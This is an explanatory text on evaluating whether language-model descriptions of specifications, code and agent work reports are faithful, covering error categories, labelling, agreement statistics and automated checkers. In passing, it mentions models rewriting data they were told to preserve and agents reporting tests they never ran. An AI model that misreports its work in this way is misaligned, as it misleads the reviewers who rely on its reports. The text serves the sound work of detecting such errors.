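# Checking whether a language model's description of a technical artefact matches the artefact

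## What it means for a description to match its artefact

A language model is a computer program that generates text, and much of that text now describes something else, such as a document, a piece of code, a software update, or the work done by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). People often read these descriptions in place of the thing described. An engineer who builds from a one-page summary of a forty-page specification relies on the two agreeing on every point that matters to the build. To test whether they agree, someone has to check each statement in the summary against the specification.

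An *artefact* is the thing being described. It may be a document, a piece of code, a code change, a record of work, a formal statement or a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). A *description* is any text a model writes to tell a reader what an artefact contains, does or shows. A *claim* is one checkable statement within a description. A sentence can contain several claims, and each must be judged separately.

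Readers cannot tell whether a description matches its artefact from the description alone, because a model writes equally smooth sentences with the right number and with the wrong one. They are easily misled even with the source in front of them. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people a source text and a translation side by side. Some participants saw a version that a model had written to be easy to read, and others saw a version that the researchers had revised to keep more of the source. Participants rated the closer version higher for simple stories, but their ratings showed no reliable difference for dense literary and philosophical prose, even though the closer version kept more of the source there too. Literary translation differs from engineering, and a single overall rating is a coarse measure. Still, people often turn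 to a summary because the original is hard to read, so, like the participants given dense prose, they may not notice how well it matches the source.

### A worked example

Take a specification with a single requirement:

> The valve must close within 200 ms when pressure exceeds 8 bar, except in maintenance mode.

Suppose a model describes it like this:

> The valve must close within 500 ms whenever pressure rises above 8 bar, so that the pump downstream isn't damaged.

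The description reads well. It holds four claims in three sentences, and only one of them is right.

| Claim | Matching content in the specification | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure threshold is 8 bar | The same threshold | Faithful |
| The valve must close whenever pressure exceeds the threshold | The same duty, except in maintenance mode | Overstated claim, or omission |
| The time limit is 500 ms | A limit of 200 ms | Contradicted |
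| The limit protects the pump downstream | No pump and no reason for the limit | Unsupported |

A claim is *faithful* if the artefact supports it with the same scope, conditions and strength. It is *contradicted* if the artefact shows it to be false, and *unsupported* if the artefact neither establishes it nor rules it out. An unsupported claim may well be true. For example, an engineer who knows a plant might be able to confirm a claim about one of its pumps that can't be confirmed from the specification.

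Research on summarisation has older names for contradicted and unsupported claims. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "intrinsic hallucination" for output that contradicts the source and "extrinsic hallucination" for output that the source cannot verify. In its example, a news article reports that the US regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. The claim that the regulator rejected the vaccine is intrinsic, while the claim that China has already started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is extrinsic, because the article neither confirms nor contradicts it. The older names do not always match "contradicted" and "unsupported". In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) sorted errors by where the material came from. They counted "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic because its terms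 came from the article, even though they objected only that the article did not confirm it.

A faithful claim needs support close to what linguists and computer scientists call *entailment*, in which a claim must be true if the source text is true. Entailment runs one way, so the valve specification entails that the threshold is 8 bar, but that fact does not entail the whole specification. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reprints looser guidelines from an early shared test of entailment. Under those guidelines, a claim h is entailed if a human reader "would infer that h is most likely true", and the reader may use common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive. That standard may be enough for a news story, but the stricter one is better for a claim about a safety valve's closing time.

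The wording of a claim can determine whether it matches the specification. If the model had written "the valve closes within 500 ms", the claim would strictly follow from the specification, because a valve that closes within 200 ms also closes within 500 ms. The claim in the example is wrong because it gives 500 ms as the limit. An evaluator therefore has to label the claim as a reader would understand it.

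The dropped exception is hard to classify because two labels are defensible. It is an *omission*, which means the description leaves out something the reader needed from the artefact, since a technician about to service the valve certainly needs to know about maintenance mode. It is also an overstated claim, since the word "whenever" turns a conditional duty into an unconditional one. Recording both labels would count one mistake twice, so evaluators need a rule for such cases before they start counting.

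Leaving information out of a description counts as an omission, rather than ordinary shortening, when the reader needs that information. *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025), a survey of more than 40 studies, defines faithfulness as direct support from the source "without adding, omitting, or contradicting information". Taken literally, this definition would rule out every summary, because summarising means leaving things out.

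Labelling each claim in a description takes longer than giving the whole description one label, but a single label can hide an error. Many published test sets give each summary one label, on the understanding that a single unsupported sentence makes it unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) checked whether the people who supplied the labels had followed that rule. Five language models judged each sentence separately, and the paper compared the human verdict on the whole summary with the strict rule and with a plain average of the sentence verdicts. The average fitted the human verdicts better for all five models on two of the four test sets, and for three of the five on the other two. An annotator then re-read 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and confirmed 61 as real errors. A valve description with three correct claims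 and a wrong time limit could easily pass if it were judged as a whole.

### Faithful is not the same as true

Faithfulness is agreement with the artefact, whereas *factuality* is agreement with the world. Suppose a technician tests the valve, misreads the instrument, and writes in the test report that the valve closed in 180 ms, when the real figure was 280 ms. A faithful summary should still give 180 ms, because its purpose is to tell the reader what is in the report. A summary that gave 280 ms would be factual but unfaithful, and it would hide the misreading from a reviewer who could have caught it by comparing the report with the instrument's log.

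Language models sometimes correct false data even when told to preserve it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) reports an experiment with deliberately false data in which Llama 4 Scout was told to preserve every value exactly. The data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but the model wrote 1620, the correct year.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each pair identical except for its central claim, which agreed with what models generally hold to be true in one version and conflicted with it in the other. They asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarise both. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer, so a model could point out an error as long as it did not rewrite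 the source. Every model was less faithful to the conflicting documents, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, with faithful summaries for about 99% of the agreeing documents and 66.7% of the conflicting ones. In the open model Tulu-3 70B, the gap grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points after a training stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones in that study, and its documents were designed to provoke the conflict. The gap was close to zero on subjects where the models had no firm belief. A limit of 200 ms is unlikely to contradict anything a model has learned, so the model probably won't correct it. A model is more likely to correct a figure that looks like a typing error, which is the kind a reviewer most needs to see unchanged.

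The case for letting a description add true information from outside its source is much weaker for technical artefacts than for news. Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may add background knowledge if the result is true. One of their systems correctly added the year 2016 to a summary of an article on the London mayoral election that did not give the year. That does a newspaper reader no harm, but the reader of a technical description wants to know what the specification requires, and may search it for a reason that was never there. In the 2020 systems they tested, over 90% of such additions, called extrinsic hallucinations, were also false.

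### Why word-overlap scores fail

For years the standard way to score a generated text was to count the words it shares with a reference text, usually written by a person. ROUGE, developed for summarisation, counts shared single words (ROUGE-1), shared pairs of neighbouring words (ROUGE-2) or the longest sequence of words in common (ROUGE-L). BLEU, developed for machine translation, usually combines counts of shared runs of one to four words. All these scores range from 0 to 1.

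The valve example shows what goes wrong when we score two candidates against the original sentence as the reference, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The first candidate copies the sentence but changes one digit, and the second is a faithful paraphrase.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve must close within 500 ms when pressure exceeds 8 bar, except in maintenance mode. | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
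| Outside maintenance mode, the valve has 200 ms to shut once pressure rises above 8 bar. | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0 |

The sentence with the wrong digit shares 15 of its 16 words with the reference, while the correct paraphrase shares 9. The paraphrase has a BLEU score of zero because it has no three-word sequence in common with the reference. A wrong digit affects the score even less in a longer text. A 300-word copy with one wrong digit would still match 299 words, for a ROUGE-1 of 0.997.

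Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, argue that word-overlap metrics can miss factual errors because they weight every word equally, although a few words carry most of the meaning. For example, inserting "not" into "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" reverses the meaning but leaves nearly all the wording unchanged.

In real documents, too, a factual error can barely change a word-overlap score. Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, planted errors one at a time in reference notes of medical consultations. Swapping the patient's sex lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.004. Deleting a modifier, such as a dose or the side of the body, lowered it by 0.007, and inserting an invented examination finding lowered it by 0.016. Deleting 15% of the words at random lowered it by 0.081, about twenty times as much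 as swapping the patient's sex.

Legal text gives the closest parallel to the valve. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) made 373 small edits to Quebec statutes, turning "must" into "may" or multiplying an amount by ten, and measured how much each score changed. On the scale used, 0 means no change and 1 means the score changed as much as it would for an unrelated sentence. Word overlap reached 0.079. Seven newer scores, which compare numerical representations of meaning instead of spellings, did worse, at 0.022 to 0.039. An automatic test of whether each sentence entails the other reached 0.670, though Baral cautions that such tests are trained on contrasts much like these edits.

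High word overlap with the source can even be a sign that a text is made up. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) used a public collection of faithful and made-up texts. In question answering and dialogue, the made-up answers tended to share more words with the source than the faithful ones, so they treated high overlap as a warning sign. On summaries, ROUGE-L was of little use in either direction, scoring 0.563 on a measure of how well it separated bad summaries from good ones, where 0.5 is chance.

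### From labels to a rate

A *checker* is whatever decides whether a claim is faithful, which may be a person, a trained classifier, a language model acting as judge, or a test that someone runs. Two measures of its quality are *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, and *recall*, the share of the real errors that it flags. The valve description has three errors, if the missing exception counts as one. A checker that correctly flags the 500 ms limit and mistakenly flags the 8 bar threshold has a precision of one half and a recall of one third.

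Precision or recall alone can mislead. One of the scores that Faujdar and Kadvani tested caught 99.1% of the unfaithful summaries, but it flagged nearly all the faithful ones too. Its precision was 49.2% on a test set where about half the summaries were unfaithful. Precision also depends on how common errors are, so a figure from one collection may not hold for another.

The evaluator first decides which errors count and settles cases like the maintenance exception in writing. The evaluator then assembles a set of labelled descriptions. The labels come either from people who have compared each claim with the artefact or from errors the evaluator planted. The checker judges the same descriptions without access to the labels. Comparing its verdicts with the labels, which Lamsiyah and colleagues call meta-evaluation, gives its precision and recall. After this test, the evaluator can run the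 checker on new descriptions and report an error rate, corrected for the checker's own mistakes. If the checker flags 5 claims in every 100, raises no false alarms, and is known to catch only half of the errors, the rate to report is about 10 in 100.

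## Choosing which errors to count and labelling a test set

An evaluator can measure a checker's precision and recall only on descriptions whose errors are already known. The evaluator therefore needs a list of which mistakes count as errors, descriptions that contain them, and labels that a second person would also give.

### Six categories of error

Six categories cover most of the ways a description can differ from its artefact. The table applies them to the requirement that the valve must close within 200 ms when pressure exceeds 8 bar, except in maintenance mode.

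| Category | Example of the error |
|---|---|
| Wrong value or name | The time limit is 500 ms |
| Wrong relation or polarity | The valve must open when pressure exceeds 8 bar |
| Wrong source or version | The time limit is 250 ms, which was the figure in an earlier edition |
| Added content | The limit protects the pump downstream |
| Overstated scope or certainty | The valve must close whenever pressure exceeds 8 bar |
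| Omission | The description gives no time limit |

Code, change notes and agents' work reports may need finer error categories. For example, reporting a test that the agent never ran is a kind of added content, but it may need its own label.

The missing maintenance exception could count as an overstatement or an omission. If any words in the description are wrong, the labeller marks them and picks one of the first five categories. The labeller records an omission only when no words are wrong but the reader still lacks something they needed. Here the word "whenever" is wrong, so the labeller counts the mistake once, as an overstatement.

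A claim taken from the wrong version is easy to miss because it matches a real document. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) covers EU laws, Internet standards and scientific papers that contained errors and were later officially corrected or retracted. The original text stays online, so a reader who checks a model's answer against it finds the same wrong figure and concludes the answer is right. An evaluator therefore has to choose which edition of the artefact to check against, including any published corrections, before labelling starts.

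### How published schemes compare

In 2021 most studies still classified summaries only as factual or not factual. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) divided the errors into seven categories. A sentence could have the wrong predicate ("rejected" for "approved"), the wrong entity, the wrong circumstance (such as a date or place), a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing, or a wrong link between two statements. It could also contain material from outside the article, or be so ungrammatical that it meant nothing. People labelled 2,250 summaries by models of the time and found at least one error in 60% of them. Only about 1% of the errors fell outside the seven categories, but the labellers judged only the sentences in the summary, so they had no way to record omissions.

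Newer models make subtler errors, and people disagree about whether some of these count as errors. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted hallucinations by how much a reader would mind them. An *unwanted* hallucination either contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither supported nor true. A *benign* one goes beyond the passage, but common sense or general knowledge supports it and a reader would accept it. A *questionable* one is one that people would disagree about. They labelled 750 summaries, written by ten models that each summarised the same 75 passages, and gave each summary the worst label that any part of it had received.

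The choice of error classes changed how the models ranked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 48% of its summaries, which put it joint third of the ten models. When Bao and colleagues also counted questionable and benign cases, its rate rose to about 83% and it fell to seventh. A news reader might prefer the lower figure, but the higher one is more appropriate for a specification because an engineer needs to know which statements come from the document, even if the additions are sensible.

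Omissions can be the most common error when the labels include them. Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, had Llama 3.2 summarise 80 bug reports from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Each summary had three sections: the steps that reproduce the bug, what happens, and what should happen. Three of the researchers labelled the summaries as supported, incomplete or fabricated, and found 47.9% incomplete and 12.3% fabricated. The researchers had capped the summaries at 90 or 180 tokens (words or pieces of words), which probably caused some of the omissions.

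| Category | FRANK | FaithBench | Bug-report summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or name | Entity, circumstance or pronoun error | Unwanted, contradicted | No separate label |
| Wrong relation or polarity | Predicate or link error | Unwanted, contradicted | Reordered steps, in planted errors only |
| Wrong source or version | None | None | None |
| Added content | Material from outside the article | Benign if true, unwanted if not | Fabricated |
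| Overstated scope or certainty | Circumstance error, in part | No separate label | No separate label |
| Omission | None | None | Incomplete |

These matches are approximate. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) matched categories across many more test sets and found that one category in one scheme often corresponds to several in another, depending on the task and the labelling rules. Pooling published error rates by category therefore makes sense only when their labelling rules agree.

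### Natural, planted and mined errors

An evaluator can collect descriptions that models wrote and have people find the errors. The evaluator can instead plant errors in correct descriptions, or gather corrections that the artefact's authors made.

Natural errors are the most realistic, but they are slow to collect when they are rare. For *HalluPeer* (2026), annotators checked 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers and found 20 hallucinations. Some researchers find errors more efficiently by choosing hard cases. Bao and colleagues kept a passage only if five automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of its ten summaries. Two thirds of GPT-4o's summaries in that set contain some kind of hallucination, but this figure does not measure how often GPT-4o went wrong in ordinary use. Researchers can also provoke errors, for example by withholding the document that a model needs to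 answer a question. The model still makes its own mistakes, but they are mostly of the kind that a missing document causes.

Planting errors gives the evaluator as many as they want, in any category and in known places, but the mix of planted errors can be misleading. Nirujan and colleagues had a language model plant 3,800 errors in bug-report summaries by adding, removing or reordering content. They planted as many removals as additions, although incomplete sections had outnumbered fabricated ones by almost four to one in the natural summaries. Their best detector correctly identified 95.4% of the planted additions but only 38.3% of the removals. The average for these two types is 67%, but it would be about 50% if they were weighted by their natural proportions.

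Planted errors may also look artificial. GPT-4 planted the errors for *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), and people found more than 50% of them convincing and realistic, though a large share may not have been. Planting errors also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the text is free of them. HaluEval, a widely used test set, pairs false summaries written by ChatGPT with reference summaries that it treats as faithful. Zhang and colleagues re-read 27 sentences from those reference summaries after five models had flagged them, and found 24 unsupported, so a checker that correctly flagged any of those 24 would have been marked wrong.

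Even so, the best detector in HalluPeer, trained only on planted errors, caught all 20 real ones. It also had a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. If each review counts as one case, that is about 250 false alarms for 20 correct ones, a precision of roughly 7%. A test set made up half of planted errors would have hidden this low precision, because it would have had proportionally far fewer sound reviews to flag by mistake.

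Mined corrections are authoritative because they come from the people responsible for the artefact. When a developer rewrites documentation because it misdescribed the code, the change provides a known error and its fix. Such cases are scarce, and *CASCADE* (2026) kept only 71 after a manual review of 4,474 code changes. Laws and standards are another source. The EU's law database links laws to their corrections, and the publisher of Internet standards releases its list of errors in machine-readable form. An evaluator can use the corrected text as the artefact and the old wording as a claim known to be wrong. However, mining finds only errors that someone noticed and thought worth correcting. People also made many of these errors, and their mistakes may differ from a model's.

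Most evaluators will need more than one of these sources of examples. A random sample of natural descriptions shows how common each category of error is, and planting errors can add examples of the categories that are too rare in the sample to measure.

### Labelling claims instead of whole texts

A labeller can judge a whole description, a sentence, a single claim or an exact run of words. Giving the whole text one label takes the least work, but it can hide an error. Suppose a summary has three sentences, one of them false, and each true sentence scores 1 and each false one 0. Under a strict rule, the summary gets the score of its worst sentence, which is 0. The average score is 0.67, and a labeller who goes by overall impression may well pass the summary, a tendency Zhang and colleagues call *averaging bias*.

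The five judge models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. If labellers had applied the strict rule, the lowest sentence score should follow the published labels more closely than the average score does. The re-reading covered up to 25 summaries from each test set that were labelled "faithful" but in which every model had flagged something. It covered only the sentences that all five models had flagged.

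The correlations in the table are for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five models overall.

| Test set | Summaries | Correlation, lowest score | Correlation, average score | Models for which the average fitted better | "Faithful" summaries in which all five models flagged something | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
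| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The gaps between the two correlations are small, but the bias can still be strong. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with a perfect judge, the correlation for the average was only 0.03 higher even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

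A poor judge model could produce the same pattern even if the labellers were unbiased. One false alarm reduces the lowest score to zero but barely changes the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated what share of sentences a model could misjudge before the comparison became unreliable. The limit was 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For the other two sets, no error rate below 50% would make the comparison unreliable. They labelled a sample of 492 sentences themselves and estimated the models' error rates at 10% to 28.6%, each below its limit. However, the sample was small. They say the confidence intervals are also below the limits, but their appendix shows intervals for AggreFact-CNN that reach 22% to 26%, above the 17.5% limit.

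The two sets with the clearest correlations are the weakest evidence about how people label. In AggreFact-Other, 54% of the sampled sentences were fragments or otherwise unclear. HaluEval's labels come from how its makers built it, so they aren't evidence of how labellers behave. The re-reading is more convincing because, excluding HaluEval, it confirmed 37 of 51 flagged sentences as errors in summaries labelled "faithful".

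Sentence labels have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Zhang and colleagues took 10,270 human-labelled sentences from two other test sets and had a model split each into about five claims. The average claim score again fitted the human labels better than the lowest claim score, for all five models on both sets. The models unanimously flagged a claim in 13.9% of the sentences that people had passed in one set and 9.8% in the other. A re-reading of 20 such sentences confirmed nine errors. One sentence cited Resolution 20-0386 where the source had 21-0386. Another reported unanimous support for a resolution where the source recorded only that "the ayes have it".

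Zhang and colleagues call for more structured labelling, but they did not test a remedy. The natural remedy is to label each claim separately and then apply a rule to those labels to get the verdict on the whole text, so that nobody has to judge the text as a whole. People can still misjudge a single claim, but a wrong resolution number is harder to overlook when it is the only thing to check.

A drawback of claim labels is that the error rate depends on how finely the labeller splits the text. The earlier valve description had three errors in four claims, or 75%. A labeller who also listed "the requirement concerns a valve" and "the valve responds to pressure" would find three errors in six claims, or 50%. The evaluator needs to write down one splitting rule and apply it to every description.

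Having people mark the exact words at fault usually creates more disagreement than it is worth. Belikova and Rykov studied 154 texts in which several people had marked the hallucinated words. They scored how well each person's marks matched those of the majority of the others, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.65 when they counted shared characters and 0.29 when the marks had to start and end in the same places.

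### Rules, evidence and undecidable claims

Even careful labellers disagree if nobody has told them what a reader may fairly infer. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) rechecked 1,749 examples from 14 public test sets. Four models judged each example, and people then examined the 344 cases in which a model had disagreed with the published label and given reasons that passed an automatic check. They found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous examples, together about 16% of the total. The true share may be higher, because nobody examined the examples on which the models agreed with the labels. After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small model trained for this kind of checking, fell from second place to fifth.

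Of the ambiguous examples, 38% involved something that the source left incomplete or only hinted at, and 30% involved wording with more than one meaning. Another 20% depended on outside knowledge and 10% on rounding. Written rules can settle many such cases in advance. For a valve specification, the rules might allow a labeller to convert units and expand abbreviations that the document defines, but not to round a limit or rely on how valves of that type usually work.

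Summary content that draws on outside knowledge should have its own label. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise FaithBench's "benign" and "questionable" classes as too subjective to apply consistently, and define their own classes by entailment. Let D be the document, E reliable outside knowledge and s a sentence in the summary.

- *Supported*: D entails s.
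- *Contradicting*: D entails that s is false.
- *Out-dependent*: D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do.
- *Fabricated*: D does not contradict s, and D and E together do not entail it.

In one of their examples, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. That is true, but the article supports it only for a reader who knows that the winner receives a green jacket. About 9% of sentences across the models they tested were out-dependent in this way, while roughly 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinations. An out-dependent claim in a technical description is unsupported, but labelling it separately lets the evaluator report the error rate with and without such claims.

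The rules must also state that the test measures faithfulness, not truth, because confusing the two systematically biases the labels. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examined faithfulness labels in tests that were meant to measure truth. The labels marked many true elaborations as hallucinations, and removing these elaborations cut the false-positive rate from 52.9% to 23.2%. In a test of faithfulness, the risk is instead that a labeller who knows the subject will accept a true statement that the artefact does not contain.

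Every label should come with the passage that decides it, so that another person can check the decision. An unsupported claim has no such passage, so the labeller can list the sections they searched instead. Ding and colleagues required a web address for each out-dependent sentence, and evidence and reasoning for each unfaithful one. Their labellers also answered intermediate questions, such as whether the document supported the sentence, and the labelling tool rejected any label that did not fit the answers. Labelling this carefully takes time, and Seo and colleagues' labellers needed about four minutes for each of their difficult examples.

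Some claims are too ambiguous to label as right or wrong. One summary in Ding and colleagues' set described a factory as "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The date could apply to the protests or to the move. The protests did take place in 2007, but the document doesn't give that date for the move. A labeller should mark such a claim as undecidable and record both readings, because choosing one would favour any checker that happened to interpret the claim the same way. The evaluator can then exclude these claims from precision and recall and report how many there were.

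### Two labellers and Cohen's kappa

Two people should label each claim without seeing each other's answers. The share of claims on which they agree can flatter them when errors are rare, because two people who pass almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of claims on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two labellers judge 100 claims:

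| | B passes the claim | B flags an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes the claim | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A flags an error | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 claims, so pₒ is 0.90. Each passes 90% of the claims, so by chance they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of them and both flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes pₑ 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. The low figure is fair, because they both flagged only five of the 15 claims that at least one of them flagged. If each flagged half the claims and they still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80. Kappas from test sets with different base rates are therefore hard to compare.

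Related measures handle more than two labellers. Pagnoni and colleagues had three people label each of 4,942 sentences and report agreement of 0.58 on whether a sentence contained an error. Agreement on the category of error was only 0.39, even though they counted only sentences that all three had marked as wrong. Bao and colleagues report agreement of 0.75 when labels were grouped as either consistent or unwanted, but 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate class. Both figures were calculated after the labellers had discussed their disagreements, and agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as zero. An evaluator should calculate agreement before any discussion, because agreement afterwards partly reflects how persuasive the labellers were.

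High agreement does not show that the labels are right, because two people can miss the same error. *STORYSUMM* (2024), a study of story summaries, found that one labelling procedure with hired annotators caught only two thirds of the errors that several procedures caught together. Showing annotators a model's suggestions uncovered the most errors, but it also led them to accept some errors that were not real. It is safer to show the suggestions after both annotators have finished their own labels.

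The choice of labellers matters as much as the procedure, and a long specification needs labellers who can read it as its intended users would. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on online workers, only 24% of whom passed a simple and visible attention check, and concludes that such workers are unsuited to long inputs that call for judgement. Pagnoni and colleagues got much better results from online workers, whose majority verdicts agreed with an expert's at a kappa of 0.86. However, their texts were short news summaries, and each worker had to score above 85% on a qualifying test and then face regular checks with planted errors.

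The last step is adjudication, in which the two labellers, or a third person, settle disagreements by going back to the quoted passages. Bao and colleagues encouraged their labellers to keep their labels if they were confident, so that the more forceful person didn't win by default. Ding and colleagues had a second person review every label, then ran five models on the clear-cut cases. If any model's answer differed from the label, people looked at the sentence again and made the final decision. If a dispute remains, the evaluator should put the claim in the undecidable group and keep both original labels on file.

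## Checking claims against a source document

Once the evaluator has a labelled test set, they choose a checker. For a text document, there are two basic methods. *Split-and-verify* splits the description into claims and looks up each one in the source. *Entailment scoring* compares every sentence of the description with every passage of the source and gives each pair a score.

### Split and verify

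Suppose a model describes the valve specification in two sentences:

> The valve has to close when pressure exceeds 8 bar, except in maintenance mode. It must do so within 500 ms.

Split-and-verify has five steps:

1. Divide the description into claims. Here each sentence is one claim.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. The second becomes "When pressure exceeds 8 bar outside maintenance mode, the valve must close within 500 ms".
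3. Find the passages in the source that bear on each claim. A checker can read a one-page specification whole, but in a forty-page one it has to search for everything about the valve and about maintenance mode.
4. Judge whether those passages support the claim. They support the first claim and contradict the second, because the limit is 200 ms.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score for the whole description.

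The usual score is the supported share:

supported share = number of supported claims / number of claims

The description above scores 1/2. Omissions don't lower the score, so a description that makes one safe claim and leaves out everything else scores 1.

A mistake in an early step carries through to the score. If the rewriting step replaces "it" with the wrong valve, a correct claim may fail. If the search step misses the maintenance exception on another page, the claim that the valve must *always* close above 8 bar will pass.

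FActScore, a method from 2023, computes the supported share in this way, and later methods changed individual steps. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) ran FActScore and three of these later methods in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. SAFE searches the web up to five times for each claim and does not count claims that are irrelevant to the original question. VeriScore ignores opinions, metaphors and hypothetical statements, and scores each remaining claim between 0 and 1 instead of giving a yes or no. FaStFact saves time by accepting the model's immediate verdict when the model's confidence is very high and searching for evidence only on the other claims.

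These differences make the scores hard to compare. For a text with seven supported claims, two unsupported claims and one irrelevant claim, FActScore gives 7/10, or 0.70, while SAFE gives 7/9, or 0.78. The four methods also test claims against outside knowledge, so using them to measure faithfulness requires restricting the evidence to the artefact. VeriScore's filter needs care with specifications, because it could treat a requirement that starts with "if" as a hypothetical statement.

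### How a bad split hides an error

Splitting can remove the very words that make a sentence wrong. Take this description:

> In maintenance mode, the valve must close within 200 ms when pressure exceeds 8 bar.

The specification exempts maintenance mode, so the sentence is false. A careless split might produce three claims:

| Claim after a careless split | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| The valve must close within 200 ms | Supported |
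| The valve must close when pressure exceeds 8 bar | Supported |
| The system has a maintenance mode | Supported |

The false sentence scores 3/3. If the splitter keeps the condition with the duty, the sentence is one claim, which the source contradicts, so it scores 0/1.

The splitting rule should keep words such as "when", "unless", "except" and "not" attached to whatever they limit. A stricter judge would not solve the problem. It could reject "The valve must close within 200 ms" because the source makes this requirement conditional, but it would then also reject the same fragment when it came from a correct description. As a safeguard, the checker can also judge each original sentence whole, and a person can review any sentence that fails even though all its pieces passed.

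On average, splitting claims into smaller facts has little effect on a checker's accuracy. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 split the claims in 12 test sets and ran ten checkers on the results. Average scores changed by between −0.2 and +0.5 points out of 100. Rewriting the claims so that each made sense on its own never raised a score and lowered it by at most 0.3 points. However, the inputs were already single claims, so there was little to split.

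A whole summary usually contains several claims, which can be checked together or separately. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran seven trained classifiers on four test sets, once on whole summaries and once claim by claim. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faithful summaries that a checker passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags, so guessing scores 50%. Splitting summaries into claims raised average balanced accuracy for four classifiers, by up to 6.9 points, and lowered it for three, by at most 2.3. An evaluator therefore has to test whether splitting makes a given checker more accurate. Splitting also lets the reader see which claim to look at, even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

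### Entailment scoring

Entailment scoring needs no splitting into claims and no search. It relies on a classifier that takes two pieces of text and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. SummaC, a method from 2022, made such classifiers usable on whole documents by applying them to small pieces. The evaluator cuts the source into passages p₁ to pₙ and the description into sentences s₁ to sₘ, and the classifier scores every pair. Each sentence keeps its highest score, since one supporting passage is enough, and the description gets the average over its sentences:

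score = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(pᵢ, sⱼ)

Here E(pᵢ, sⱼ) is the estimated probability that passage i entails sentence j. (SummaC's standard version subtracts the probability of contradiction from it.)

Suppose that the valve specification has three passages:

- A: The valve must close within 200 ms when pressure exceeds 8 bar, except in maintenance mode.
- B: Turning the key switch puts the system in maintenance mode.
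- C: The controller reads the pressure every 50 ms.

The table scores a description with four sentences. The numbers are invented, but a classifier of this kind could plausibly produce them.

| Sentence in the description | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside maintenance mode, the valve must close within 200 ms when pressure exceeds 8 bar. | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| The key switch triggers an alarm. | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
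| Turning the key switch suspends the 200 ms limit. | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| The controller reads the pressure 20 times a second. | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The average is (0.96 + 0.06 + 0.30 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.43. With a cut-off of 0.5, the method flags the last three sentences, although only the claim about the alarm lacks support.

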